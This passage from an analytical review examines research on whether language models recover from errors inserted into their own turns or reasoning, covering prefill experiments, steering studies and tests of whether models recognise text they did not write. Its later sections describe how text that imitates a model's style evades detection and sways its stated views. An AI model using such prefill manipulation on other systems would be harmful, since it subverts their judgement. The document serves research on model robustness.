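To account for the effect of "Wait", Petrova and Vejsiu set ρ to 0.95. This gives a threshold of 0.05/1.95, or about 0.026, and they estimate κ for "Wait" at 0.243, well above it. But their theorem predicts no blind spot at ρ = 0.95, so there is nothing for "Wait" to remove. For the two ordinary chat models they measured, ρ was 1.31 and 1.22, which gives a negative threshold that any word would pass. The derivation is also faulty, because it leads to the condition that κ must be smaller than κ*, but they then state the opposite.

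A more basic problem is that the model's "own error" means something different in the proof than in Tsui's experiment. The proof assumes that an external error enters as fixed text, while an internal one arises as a disturbance while the model is writing. In the experiment, both errors are fixed text that somebody else put into the transcript, so this difference can't explain Tsui's results.

Petrova and Vejsiu report that ρ was above 1 in models fine-tuned on examples and below 1 in models trained by reward. The reward-trained models also had much smaller blind spots. Even if these measurements are sound, the two groups were trained differently, and many other properties would distinguish them just as well.

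### Where models learn to look again

Tsui's own explanation is the training data. He counted correction markers, including "Wait", "But", "However" and "Hmm", in collections that developers use for fine-tuning. In the ordinary collections, the median example contains none and 95% of examples contain at most one. In two large collections of reasoning, the medians are 30 and 170. Reasoning examples are far longer, and "but" has other uses, so the difference per page of text must be smaller than these counts suggest. Still, a model trained only on polished answers has few examples of an assistant correcting itself, because the people who write those answers delete their mistakes before anyone reads them.

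The models' replies show the same asymmetry. On school mathematics, they used 179.5% more correction markers when the error was in the user's turn than when it was in their own.

Reasoning models had small or, in some cases, negative blind spots. Qwen3 models allow a close comparison because the same network can run with or without thinking, depending on the prompt format. Averaged over the three test sets, Qwen3-14B corrected 12% of the errors in its own turn with thinking off, 84% with thinking on, and 87% with thinking off but "Wait" added.

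Earlier work on small models helps separate noticing a mistake from acting on it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch on artificial word problems in which each quantity depends on others. The typical mistake is to start calculating a quantity before the ones it depends on are known. Although the training solutions contained no errors, a simple classifier reading the model's internal state could tell with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to be calculated. When the model named a quantity too early, its internal state already indicated the problem in about 60% of cases, but the model continued anyway.

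This is a clear example of a network registering an error without acting on it. On Bickhard's account, error detection also requires the conflict to affect what the system does. Ye and colleagues added that effect with an external program. Whenever the classifier signalled a mistake, the program deleted the sentence and had the model try again, up to ten times per solution. Accuracy improved, although the model still found a better step only by chance.

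They then trained new models on solutions in which each wrong step is immediately followed by its correction. These models learned to correct themselves without the classifier, and they rarely reproduced such errors in their own solutions, even when the training solutions had an error inserted at about half of the steps. Light fine-tuning barely improved the accuracy of a model that had seen only correct solutions, and only retraining all of its weights on plenty of examples worked.

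That seems to contradict Tsui, whose light fine-tuning on 5,306 examples had a large effect. The likely reason for the difference is that Llama had already been trained on a great deal of ordinary text, in which people correct each other and sometimes themselves. Fine-tuning could then bring out a pattern that was absent from the training data of Ye and colleagues' models. If so, models learn to correct themselves at least partly from examples of correction, and being able to recognize an error doesn't automatically lead them to correct it.

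### Reflections that change nothing

Reasoning models write "Wait" without being prompted, but their reflections rarely fix a mistake, according to *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025). The study tested eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. Another model found every point where the reasoning reached a possible answer, and the text between one answer and the next counted as a reflection. More than 90% of reflections ended in the answer they had started from, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer took up between 17% and 48% of all tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

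The 2% figure understates how useful reflection is, because most first answers were right and left nothing to correct. For Qwen3-8B, stopping at the first answer lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. About 19% of the first answers were therefore wrong, and the later reasoning made up for roughly a fifth of them. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where mistakes are more common, which is harder to reconcile with the understanding hypothesis.

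Kang and colleagues also tried to train the skill by fine-tuning two models on reasoning from the same 6,000 problems, varying the share of examples in which a reflection repaired a wrong answer. Whether the share was 0% or 100%, the chance that a wrong answer would be followed by a right one stayed between about 4% and 6%. Tsui's fine-tuning did work, but on planted errors in problems that the model could often solve, whereas Kang and colleagues measured mistakes the models had made themselves. Training can apparently teach a model to recheck its answer, but this helps only when its second attempt is better.

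A reflection could still be a sign of understanding if it tends to occur when something is wrong. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for changes of strategy in more than a million pieces of written reasoning, mostly by small models. These changes occurred in about 6.3% of cases, usually with lower accuracy. In mathematics, GPT-4o was right 34% of the time when it changed strategy and 66% when it didn't.

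They conclude that such changes are symptoms of unstable reasoning, not a means of self-correction. But if a model changes course mainly when its reasoning is going badly, its accuracy will be low in those cases even if the change helps, just as people who have recently seen a doctor are less healthy than average even if the doctor helped. For one small model, the association between changes and lower accuracy remained when they compared different attempts at the same mathematics problem, so the problem's difficulty can't be the only cause. However, the attempts with a change may already have gone wrong before it.

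In a second experiment, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro chose when the model should reconsider. They had a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model answer each mathematics problem, then asked again with the added words "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt fixed 50,574 wrong answers and spoiled 23,500 right ones. Since there were about twice as many wrong answers as right ones, each figure is roughly 23% of its group. A model that never checked its first answer, but solved every problem again with somewhat more success, could produce these numbers.

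Other methods do better at leaving right answers alone. *REIN* (2026) describes training models to reflect on a draft and withhold answers they can't support. Reflection corrected 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11%) and spoiled 22 of 2,454 right ones (0.9%). Solving every problem twice could produce a similar difference, since a model usually gets an easy problem right both times. The withheld answers are better evidence that something in the process distinguished bad drafts from good ones. Most of the 262 came from wrong or unreliable drafts, although fewer than a quarter of all drafts were wrong.

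It also matters whether reflecting does more than give the model another try. *Reflective Confidence* (2025) compares reflecting with retrying at points where a model's confidence drops. Going back one sentence and continuing from there rescued 35.4% of the attempts, and prompting the model to reflect on the flaw worked better. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), most reflection after an answer was shallow monitoring that seldom led to a real revision, but prompts for a fuller reflection fixed 69.3% of cases where self-correction had failed. As with Tsui's "Wait", the models could correct more errors when prompted than they did on their own.

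### Who noticed the error?

In these experiments, a model that leaves "17 × 24 = 428" uncorrected in its own turn may correct the same error in the user's turn, or in its own after a single word that reveals nothing about multiplication. Such failures are therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is missing, which gives the understanding hypothesis a good answer to critics who cite them. People also overlook slips in their own writing that they would spot in a colleague's.

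The comparison with people is limited, because someone who rereads "1 + 1 = 3" in their own notes will see that it is wrong without being told that somebody else wrote it. Functional understanding has to hold when the role changes, and the blind spot directly measures how far these models fall short of that. Whether they used what they knew depended on a label, a position in the dialogue or a word, and a surface heuristic could respond to any of these.

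Another problem with counting the corrections after "Wait" in the models' favour is that Tsui added the word only to wrong answers, because every item in his test sets contains an error. He already knew the answer was wrong, so the model only had to act on his hint, whereas the argument from recovery requires the model to detect the error itself. Adding "Wait" to correct answers as well would have exposed a model that always drops its previous answer at that word.

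Correcting an error thus takes at least two abilities, and a model can have one without the other. The first is working out the right answer, and there is strong evidence that these models can often do this. The second is starting to look for the answer at the right moment. Training on examples of correction clearly makes models start more often, but it is much less clear that they start because of the error. Habit explains most of what the ordinary chat models did in Tsui's tests.

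## Recovering in the middle of an answer

A model that leaves "1 + 1 = 3" uncorrected may have stopped writing only because its answer was already complete. Experimenters can rule this out by corrupting the reasoning before the model reaches an answer. The model then has to keep writing, and its next steps show whether it builds on the error.

### How to insert an error into a chain of reasoning

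A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. In the basic experiment, a model solves a problem correctly. The experimenter then changes a number in the written steps, deletes everything after it, and lets the model continue from there. In the multiplication example, the text might break off after "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 88, so". This text is a prefill, although the model wrote most of it.

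Suppose a model's partial answer contains "17 × 20 = 340" and the error "17 × 4 = 88". If the model continues with "17 × 24 = 428", it has followed the error. It could also write "wait, 17 × 4 is 68" and arrive at 408, or go straight to "17 × 24 = 408", even though 340 and 88 add up to 428. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (Yee, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls a recovery faithful if the text identifies and repairs the error, and unfaithful if the right answer appears with no repair.

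A recovery is "faithful" in this sense if a reader can follow the text to the answer, even if the text doesn't describe what happened inside the network. A model may write "wait" without having detected an error, and a model that goes straight to 408 may have detected the error internally. So a faithful recovery doesn't necessarily support the understanding hypothesis. An unfaithful one doesn't refute it, though it does show that the answer came at least partly from a computation that the text leaves out.

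The boundary is also less sharp in practice. Yee and colleagues had three students classify the responses by hand. A recovery counted as faithful if the model immediately restated the right value or redid the calculation, even without commenting on the error. In one of their examples, Carmen has $100, Samantha has $25 more than Carmen, and Daisy has $50 more than Samantha. The researchers changed Samantha's $125 to $123 in two places. GPT-4 used the wrong figure to work out that Daisy had $173, then added $100, $125 and $173 to get $398 instead of the correct $400. It had silently restored Samantha's amount but kept Daisy's, which depended on the error.

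### Evidence for the right value

To find out what makes a model recover, Yee and colleagues inserted three types of error into GPT-4's solutions to school mathematics problems. A copying error changes a number that has already appeared correctly, so the model can find the right value by looking back. A calculation error changes a result where it first appears. A propagated error changes the same result in two places, which makes the text look more consistent. They tested the version of GPT-4 from March 2023, so the results are now of historical interest. Averaged over four collections of problems, they were:

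| Type of error | Faithful recovery | Unfaithful recovery | No recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying | 66% | 31% | 3% |
| Calculation | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| Propagated | 17% | 25% | 58% |

More evidence for the right value made faithful recoveries far more common but had a smaller effect on unfaithful ones. In two of the four collections, unfaithful recoveries were most common after propagated errors.

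Yee and colleagues conclude that models recover through two distinct mechanisms. They borrow the reasoning from neuropsychology, where a change that affects one ability much more than another suggests that the two abilities depend on different processes. One mechanism might compare a number with the surrounding text and write out a correction. The other might rely less on the written steps to produce the answer, in which case repeating the wrong number would do less harm.

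However, the percentages exaggerate the contrast, because a response with a faithful recovery can't also count as an unfaithful one. Among the responses without a faithful recovery, the share that still reached the right answer falls from 92% for copying errors to 46% for calculation errors and 30% for propagated errors, so unfaithful recovery also seems to depend on the evidence. A single process could produce a similar pattern if the model detected errors in one way but commented on them only when the evidence was strong.

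A second experiment fits that simpler account about equally well. The researchers raised a number by either 1 or 101 and also tested Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. All three models recovered more often from the larger error. For GPT-4, faithful recoveries rose from 55% to 87% and unfaithful ones fell from 21% to 10%. For Claude 3 Opus, faithful recoveries stayed at 2 to 3% while unfaithful ones rose from 61% to 87%. Both models were evidently sensitive to the size of the error, but only GPT-4 usually wrote out the correction. This sensitivity is some evidence that the content of the error matters, although a model needs only a rough estimate to reject a number that is 101 too high.

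In the third experiment, Yee and colleagues replaced ten characters in the text before the error with random ones and left the numbers unchanged. This raised Claude 3 Opus's recovery rate from 68% to 99% and GPT-4's from 77% to 87%. The random characters contained no information about the right value, so a surface cue was enough to make recovery more likely. A careful reader would also trust the figures less in a document full of typing errors, and the models still had to find the right number. But they did not make those extra recoveries when the wrong number was the only sign of an error.

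### Wrong reasoning followed by a right answer

Newer reasoning models make unfaithful recovery easier to study because they separate their thinking from the final answer. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write the opening of a solution with one arithmetic mistake in it. They placed this opening at the start of another model's thinking and let that model continue.

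In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The inserted text gave 3 + 4 as 6, and the model carried the error through its thinking to reach a total of $20. In its final answer, the model added 3 and 4 correctly and gave the right total, $18, without mentioning the earlier figure.

Phan and colleagues tested three models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The models showed this hidden recovery in 55% to 77% of cases and corrected the error within their thinking in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected the error within its thinking in 43% of cases and showed hidden recovery in another 20%. The researchers argue that the models have a "hidden critique ability" that lets them detect the error without stating it.

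One alternative explanation is that the models might have memorized the answers, since GSM8K is public. To test this, the researchers created new problems with different names and numbers. Hidden recovery still occurred in 49% to 72% of cases, so memorized answers are an unlikely explanation.

The models might also have ignored their thinking and solved the problem again from the question. To test this, the researchers removed the question, leaving only the corrupted thinking. The 32-billion-parameter model still showed hidden recovery in 67% of cases, compared with 74% when it had the question. In another version, the final answer had to begin with "Based on my thinking above", and the rate was 63%.

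Phan and colleagues conclude that the models do more than bypass the corrupted reasoning, and the test without the question shows that they can recover while using it. But in the researchers' example, the thinking still contains the numbers 16, 3, 4 and 2. A model could add the 3 and the 4 again without detecting that it had written 6 before. The final answers are consistent with this, because they set out the whole calculation again. On MATH-500, a harder collection, telling the model to rely on its thinking lowered the rate of hidden recovery from 54% to 32%, which suggests that starting the calculation again accounts for a good part of hidden recovery. These recoveries require the model to do arithmetic correctly, but they don't establish that it detected the error.

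Hidden recovery also seems to help little with mistakes that the models make themselves. On GSM8K without inserted errors, when the thinking was wrong, the final answer was right only about 5% to 11% of the time, depending on the model. This is probably because, as in Tsui's tests, most of the problems where the thinking went wrong are ones the models can't solve.

#### A direction inside the network

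Phan and colleagues also looked for the proposed critique ability in the networks' internal activity. They took the average activity during final answers that recovered from an inserted error, subtracted the average during ordinary correct answers to the same questions, and called the difference the critique vector. Adding it to the network's activity raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K problems with inserted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. Adding the vector also made all four models better at finding the faulty step in written solutions. The network's internal representation of the word "wrong" had no such consistent effect.

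The vector thus affects correction, but what it represents is less clear. It was defined by comparing two groups of answers. One group had followed corrupted thinking and recovered from it, and the other had done neither. To separate these two differences, the researchers trained a classifier on the two groups, then gave it answers that had followed corrupted thinking without recovering. A classifier that responded only to recovery should have placed almost none of these answers in the recovered group. It placed 64% to 68% of them there, so it had apparently learned to recognize corrupted thinking as well.

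A second classifier, trained only on cases with inserted errors, did better. Given one recovered and one unrecovered case from GSM8K, it ranked the recovered one higher 89% to 99% of the time. But it used activity from the final answer, where the text already differs because a recovered answer contradicts the thinking before it, while an unrecovered one usually repeats that thinking. So the classifier may have detected a consequence of recovery rather than its cause.

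When the researchers translated the vector into the words it makes more likely, the list included "Wait", "Nope" and the Chinese for "but actually". The vector could represent a general tendency to doubt. More doubt alone would expose more errors but also cause more false alarms, and Qwen3-4B did become somewhat worse at accepting correct solutions. Its overall score for finding errors still improved, as did the other models' scores, so the added doubt was more often about steps that were wrong. This is modest evidence that the models' doubt responds to content.

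### Recognizing a bad thought and recovering from it

If a model can detect faulty reasoning, it should be able to say so when asked. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared how well models identify unhelpful thoughts with how well they recover from them in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* They used four kinds of unhelpful thought. One kind rambles without giving any information. Another solves an unrelated problem, such as a photosynthesis question during a polynomial task. A misdirecting thought solves a slightly different problem, such as finding p(6) instead of p(8). An incorrect thought addresses the right problem but reaches a wrong answer.

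In the recognition test, a model saw a question and a thought and had to judge the thought, for instance by saying whether it addressed that question or a different one. In the recovery test, the researchers put the same thought at the start of the model's own thinking and let it continue. They tested five models of 7 to 70 billion parameters that imitate DeepSeek-R1, using questions from mathematics, science and programming.

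The larger models recognized irrelevant thoughts almost perfectly. Yet every kind of thought the researchers inserted into a model's own thinking lowered its accuracy, by as much as 92% of the original score. The effect of size reversed when they inserted only the first tenth of an irrelevant thought. The larger models were better at recognizing such openings but worse at recovering from them, and the smallest model's accuracy was 1.3 times that of the largest. Two other families of reasoning models showed a similar trend.

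The recognition test was easier in one respect, because its instructions told the model what kind of fault to look for. Nothing in the recovery test prompted the model to check whether it was working on the right problem. The result is therefore consistent with the claim that models can understand that a thought is irrelevant, but it shows that they often fail to use that ability when they need it. This matches what Tsui found when he moved an error between the user's message and the model's own turn.

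The models were poor even at recognizing incorrect thoughts, and much less accurate at it than at solving the same questions themselves. They would have done better by working out their own solution and comparing, which is the most reliable way to check, but the instructions had told them not to solve the question.

Yang and colleagues then read 30 recoveries and 30 failures by the 70-billion-parameter model after short irrelevant thoughts. In 16 of the recoveries, the model identified in its thinking that it was on the wrong question. In nine, it returned to the right question only in the final response, and in the other five it got the answer by chance. In 28 of the failures, it continued with the irrelevant problem.

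In 29 of the 30 failures, the model also paused at least once, but only to check some detail of the wrong problem. These pauses look like self-correction, and a count of correction markers would include them. They show that a model can check its work without noticing that it is answering the wrong question.

Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped less here than "Wait" did in Tsui's experiment. For incorrect thoughts and full-length misdirecting ones, it raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points, but to no more than about half the level the models reached without an inserted thought. Instructing the models to look for mistakes made almost no difference. One likely reason the added phrase helped less here is the amount of wrong text. A full-length misdirecting thought is a finished solution with a final answer, and the model has to abandon all of it to recover.

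### Changing one step, or only the style

Models recover much more reliably when most of the reasoning before the corruption is sound. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open reasoning models on 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all the models could solve. They interrupted each model's own correct reasoning at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and made one of seven changes. They then had the model continue from the altered text eight times, and counted it as robust if at least five continuations reached the right answer.

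The table lists the changes and their effect on the length of the reasoning for QwQ-32B, one of the strongest models, on the mathematics problems:

| Change to the reasoning | Effect on length |
| --- | --- |
| Add a correct step written by another model | +8% |
| Paraphrase all the reasoning so far | −44% |
| Insert random characters into a step | +6% |
| Replace a step with a paragraph from Wikipedia | +167% |
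| Add a wrong step | +16% |
| Insert a false mathematical fact | +18% |
| Replace a step with the start of reasoning on another topic | +35% |

In most cases, the models were almost perfectly robust, and only the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, was clearly weaker. The two strongest models stayed above 99% even when the researchers added wrong steps up to five times in the same solution. This is better evidence for the understanding hypothesis than Yang and colleagues' results, because the models handled many kinds of corruption.

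The conditions were also much more favourable. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems the models could solve and usually left correct reasoning above the change, whereas the thoughts in the earlier study replaced the whole beginning. Their results suggest that this difference matters. On the logic problems, adding "Wait" after the start of unrelated reasoning raised robustness by 20.5 percentage points when the interruption came 10% of the way through, but by only 6.7 points at 90%. After a wrong step, it added less than one point at either position. The models thus had most trouble returning to the task when they had written little about it. GPT-4 likewise recovered more often when the text contained more evidence for the right value.

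#### Doubt as a response to content and to style

von Recum and colleagues used a language model to identify sentences that express doubt about the preceding reasoning. In undisturbed reasoning, this was about 15% of sentences. The share rose sharply after most of the changes, then returned to normal within about five sentences. It rose least when the added step was correct.

One of their examples shows what a content-based check might look like. In a problem about putting the digit 5 in front of a two-digit number, another model has inserted the correct step that this gives 500 plus the original number. The model continues with "Wait, actually, that's correct", tries 23 to get 523, and accepts the step. The step's unfamiliarity seems to have triggered the check, but the outcome depended on whether the step was true. A model that always rejected the previous step after writing "Wait" would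 have rejected this one. Because the example was selected, it shows that such checks occur but not how often.

The paraphrases had the opposite effect. Another language model reworded all the reasoning so far without changing its content. The researchers confirmed this by comparing 100 paraphrases with the originals. Sentences expressing doubt made up 6.8% of the paraphrased text and only 7.6% of what the models wrote next. Seven of the nine models also wrote less overall, and three of them wrote about 60% less. On the mathematics problems, paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, including the false facts. In science and logic, the random characters and Wikipedia paragraphs lowered accuracy more.

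A paraphrase adds no new error, so the drop in accuracy must come from how the models continued. The reworded text was more assertive, and the models continued in that style and checked less. In this respect they behaved like the pattern-continuing system in premise 1, except that the pattern was a level of caution. Accuracy was still high, so style was far from the only influence. But rewording alone made the models less careful and less accurate, which falls short of the functional standard.

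Recovery depended mainly on the ability of the model that had to continue, and much less on which model had written the reasoning. When the researchers switched models after a change, QwQ-32B was robust on 97.1% of the problems that the smallest model had started, compared with 99.3% of those it had started itself. The smallest model was robust on 67.1% of problems when it continued QwQ-32B's reasoning and 65.3% when it continued its own.

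Models might learn this skill from ordinary text or from their developers' later training. Von Recum and colleagues point to work by Shah and colleagues (2025), who used similar interventions to measure when the skill first appears during pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. A model that recovers at that stage can't have learned to do so from rewards for reasoning, but it could have learned from people's written corrections.

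### Disturbing the network instead of the text

In all these experiments, the corruption was in text that the model could read. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, disturbed the network's internal activity instead. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks this activity down into many features like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. They asked a model one of 38 practical questions, such as how to calculate a probability, and strengthened an unrelated feature at every token of the reply. They set the strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. A weaker disturbance has little effect, and a much stronger one makes the model write nonsense.

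In one case, researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B about probability while strengthening a feature for body positions. The model wrote about standing, sitting and lying, then said "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started a proper explanation of probability. The researchers were still strengthening the feature, and the new explanation included an irrelevant reference to Snell's law from optics. Another language model scored the first attempt at 0 and the second at 75.

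Llama 3.3 70B was the only one of the five models that restarted at all often:

| Model | Replies with a restart | Replies improved by a restart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B | At most 1.2% each | Below 1% each |

No model restarted in the 7,892 replies without a disturbance, so the disturbance clearly caused the restarts. Only one model restarted regularly, so the experiment can't show whether that model's size, design or training was responsible. The model's developers had not specifically trained it as a reasoning model. The scoring counted only explicit restarts, so a model that returned to the topic without comment did not count as recovering.

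#### Does the network sense the disturbance?

McKenzie and colleagues found a simpler explanation for the restarts than the model monitoring its own internal state. The model may be reacting to the text already in its reply. When they gave the openings of disturbed replies as prefills to the same model without any disturbance, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases and improved the answer in about 95% of those. In a comparable set of replies with the disturbance active, it restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases and improved the answer in about half of those.

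Reading the off-topic text was therefore enough to trigger a restart, and the internal disturbance made recovery harder. This counts against the model having an inner sense of being disturbed. The restarts are compatible with functional understanding but are only weak evidence for it, because an explanation of body positions shares few words with a question about probability, and a crude comparison of topics would detect the mismatch.

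Staying on topic after a restart is harder to explain because the disturbance continues. For 447 successful restarts, the researchers compared the text after the model's correction with two other kinds of reply written under the same disturbance. On a simple relevance scale, replies without any help scored 8.7, replies that began with an on-topic passage as long as the corrected text scored 30.4, and the text after the correction scored 54.5. The researchers conclude that recent on-topic text explains only about half of the improvement, and that the rest could come from the wording of the correction, internal mechanisms or both. But they included only restarts that had improved the answer and did not select the other replies for success, so some of the remaining difference may come from that selection.

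#### What happened when researchers disabled the features

To look for internal mechanisms, McKenzie and colleagues paired the 38 questions with either their own answers or answers to other questions. They found 26 features whose activity differed between the matching and mismatched pairs. They then set these features to zero in Llama 3.3 70B while it replied under the disturbance:

| Condition | Replies improved by a restart |
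| --- | --- |
| All features active | 3.8% |
| 26 selected features disabled | 2.8% |
| 26 random features with similar activity disabled | 4.2% |

Disabling the selected features reduced restarts of any kind from 7.4% to 5.5% but hardly changed the quality of first attempts. On 20 new questions about subjects such as biology and history, it reduced successful restarts by 30% to 45%. These results show that the features help cause self-correction. Because the features distinguish answers that fit their question from answers that don't, the restarts, unlike a habit of writing "Wait" at fixed points, seem to depend partly on whether the answer fits the question.

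However, about half of the 26 features were more active when the text was on topic, and disabling either half reduced restarts by a similar amount, so the features do not simply detect off-topic text. Nearly three-quarters of the restarts remained when all 26 were disabled, so other parts of the network must also be able to trigger them.

McKenzie and colleagues found it much easier to make models restart more often than to make the restarts successful. Adding an instruction to stop and get back on track after going off topic raised Llama 3.3 70B's restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7% of replies, but still only about half of the restarts helped. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of an assistant correcting an off-topic answer. The more of these examples the training included, the more often the model restarted, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed about the same.

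## Recognising words the model did not write

Llama 3.3 70B went off topic because the researchers had disturbed its internal activity, but when it restarted, it wrote that it had made a mistake. A model can evidently correct a text without identifying its source. It could also abandon a text because the text looks unlike its own writing, without detecting that it is wrong. Such a recovery would be weak evidence of understanding, so it matters whether models can distinguish their own earlier words from inserted ones, and which cues they use.

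### What there is to recognize

A chat model has no memory of writing its earlier turns, so it can't look up whether it wrote a line such as "17 × 24 = 428". At most, it can judge whether it would have written the line at that point.

A model's judgement about whether it wrote a line can be wrong in both directions. Because models choose their words partly at random, a model sometimes writes a line to which it assigned a low probability, and may later judge that the line was inserted. An inserted line can also match exactly what the model would have written, in which case the transcript contains no evidence of the insertion.

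The judgement also mixes style with content, since a line can be improbable because its layout is unusual or because it contains a wrong number. An experimenter therefore has to vary the two separately to find out why a model classifies a line as not its own.

### Disowning a preference and returning to it

Wang and colleagues did this with questions about trivial preferences, such as whether a model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They chose trivial topics because a model that breaks off a harmful transcript may be reacting to the content rather than to who wrote it. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 652 of the 1,527 questions consistently enough for the researchers to use.

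They inserted text in three places. In the first condition, the model had to continue reasoning that broke off mid-sentence. In the second, it had to continue a reply from roughly the first 25 words. In the third, the inserted text was a complete earlier turn, and the user then asked for one final answer. Each text argued for or against the model's usual choice. The texts that argued for the usual choice are controls, because the model didn't write them either, but they contain no opinion that it would reject.

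For the main results, the tested model had written the inserted text itself, in a separate request that told it which option to favour. This makes the test harder than it sounds, because the words came from outside the conversation but were still the model's own.

To measure detection, the researchers waited until the model had replied, then asked it whether someone had inserted any of its earlier words. The model had to answer "me" or "not me" immediately, without reasoning. To measure resistance, they had GPT-5 judge whether the reply ended up going in a different direction from the inserted text.

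They report detection as balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of altered conversations disowned + share of unaltered conversations accepted)

The score is the average of two shares, the insertions a model catches and the unaltered conversations it recognises as its own, so a model that always answers "me" scores 50%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 67.6% when the inserted reasoning opposed its preference. It never answered "not me" for an unaltered conversation, so it caught about 35% of the insertions (2 × 67.6% − 100%). When the insertions were complete earlier turns, it caught only about 9%.

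These rates depend heavily on the question the researchers asked. With a more helpful question, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the inserted reasoning. With the standard question, four of the eight models, including Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek V3, hardly ever labelled any text as not their own.

#### Do detection and resistance go together?

Across all models, kinds of insertion and directions of argument, the correlation between balanced accuracy and resistance was only 0.08. The models and conditions with the most detection were not the ones with the most resistance. But this correlation uses averages, so it doesn't show whether detection and resistance are related within a single conversation.

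For inserted reasoning that opposed Opus 4.5's preference, the published rates allow a rough reconstruction:

| | Moved away from the inserted view | Followed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answered "not me" | 24% | 11% |
| Answered "me" | 25% | 40% |

Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted view in about two-thirds of the conversations where it disowned the inserted words, and in under 40% of those where it accepted them as its own. Detection and resistance therefore tended to occur together here, but in half of the conversations where the model resisted, it had not detected the insertion. A model can evidently return to its own view while believing that it wrote the opposite one.

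The association between resisting an insertion and detecting it is hard to interpret because the model answers the question about authorship after it has already replied, so it can use its own change of mind as evidence. In one case, the inserted reasoning favoured saltwater, but Opus 4.5 answered "Freshwater". When the researchers asked, it gave this contradiction as its reason for suspecting an insertion. Where the insertion was a complete earlier turn, about half of its explanations cited a contradiction of this kind. Resistance can therefore lead to detection, whereas the argument from recovery depends on the model registering a problem before it changes course.

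### Style for one, preference for the other

To separate style from content, Wang and colleagues had four other models reword the inserted texts while keeping the arguments. They then estimated how much changing the style and changing the position each affected the odds of detection and of resistance. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a model detects 20% of insertions, multiplying its odds of detection by 4.7 raises the rate to about 54%, and multiplying them by 1.7 raises it to about 30%.

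| Model | Detection, another model's style | Detection, opposing view | Resistance, another model's style | Resistance, opposing view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | × 4.7 | × 1.7 | × 1.6 | × 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | × 5.7 | × 1.8 | × 1.1 | × 17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | × 22.7 | × 1.7 | × 0.7 | × 6.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | × 1.0 | × 3.7 | × 0.6 | × 13.5 |

In the three Claude models, detection depended mainly on style, and resistance depended almost entirely on the position the text took. Allowing for differences between questions lowers the 1.6 for Opus 4.5 to about 1.1, which is indistinguishable from no effect. In Gemini 3 Flash, detection depended on whether the text took an opposing view, not on its style.

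Models also detected fewer insertions when the inserted text imitated their style more closely. The researchers gave each model five of its own ordinary answers to imitate when it wrote the texts for insertion. Opus 4.5's detection rate fell from about 35% to 6% for reasoning and to zero for the other two kinds of text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 disowned 4% of the inserted reasoning, down from 89%. The imitations still argued for the option the model didn't prefer, so that mismatch alone was rarely enough for the model to detect the insertion.

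At the other extreme, the researchers rewrote the texts in pirate dialect, in capital letters or in a cutesy internet style full of stutters. Opus 4.5 denied having written about nine in ten of the texts in each style. Gemma 3 27B denied having written 96% of the cutesy texts but only 1% of those in capitals, and DeepSeek V3 accepted every text in pirate dialect as its own.

The large effect of position on resistance is weak evidence that models weigh arguments. A model that ignored all inserted text and gave its default answer would also show a very large effect, because there is almost nothing to resist when the text already supports that answer. In support of this reading, resistance rose steeply with how consistently Opus 4.5 had given its usual answer, while detection stayed flat. The model also had no falsehood to find, since neither indie games nor blockbusters is the correct answer.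 These experiments therefore show that models return to their defaults, which is one way of recovering without understanding.

#### When the inserted view is plainly wrong

Questions with a more definite answer are closer to the multiplication example. Wang and colleagues assembled 331 such questions about ethics and the model's own character. In one, a person wakes their niece for school, and in the inserted turn, this is condemned for disturbing her sleep. When the user asked for a final answer, Opus 4.5 wrote that waking her was fine and that its first response had been "overthinking it to an absurd degree".

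On these questions, resistance to inserted reasoning rose from 49% to 87%, while balanced accuracy fell from 67% to 53%, close to guessing. Hardly any replies denied having written the inserted text; instead, Opus 4.5 either objected to the question or treated the inserted view as its own mistake.

A low detection rate is more favourable to the argument from recovery than a high one would be. Opus 4.5 abandoned bad arguments that it took to be its own, so suspicion about their origin can't explain the recovery. A default answer could still explain it, because "yes" is the obvious answer when someone asks whether they may wake a child for school.

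### Cues in longer transcripts

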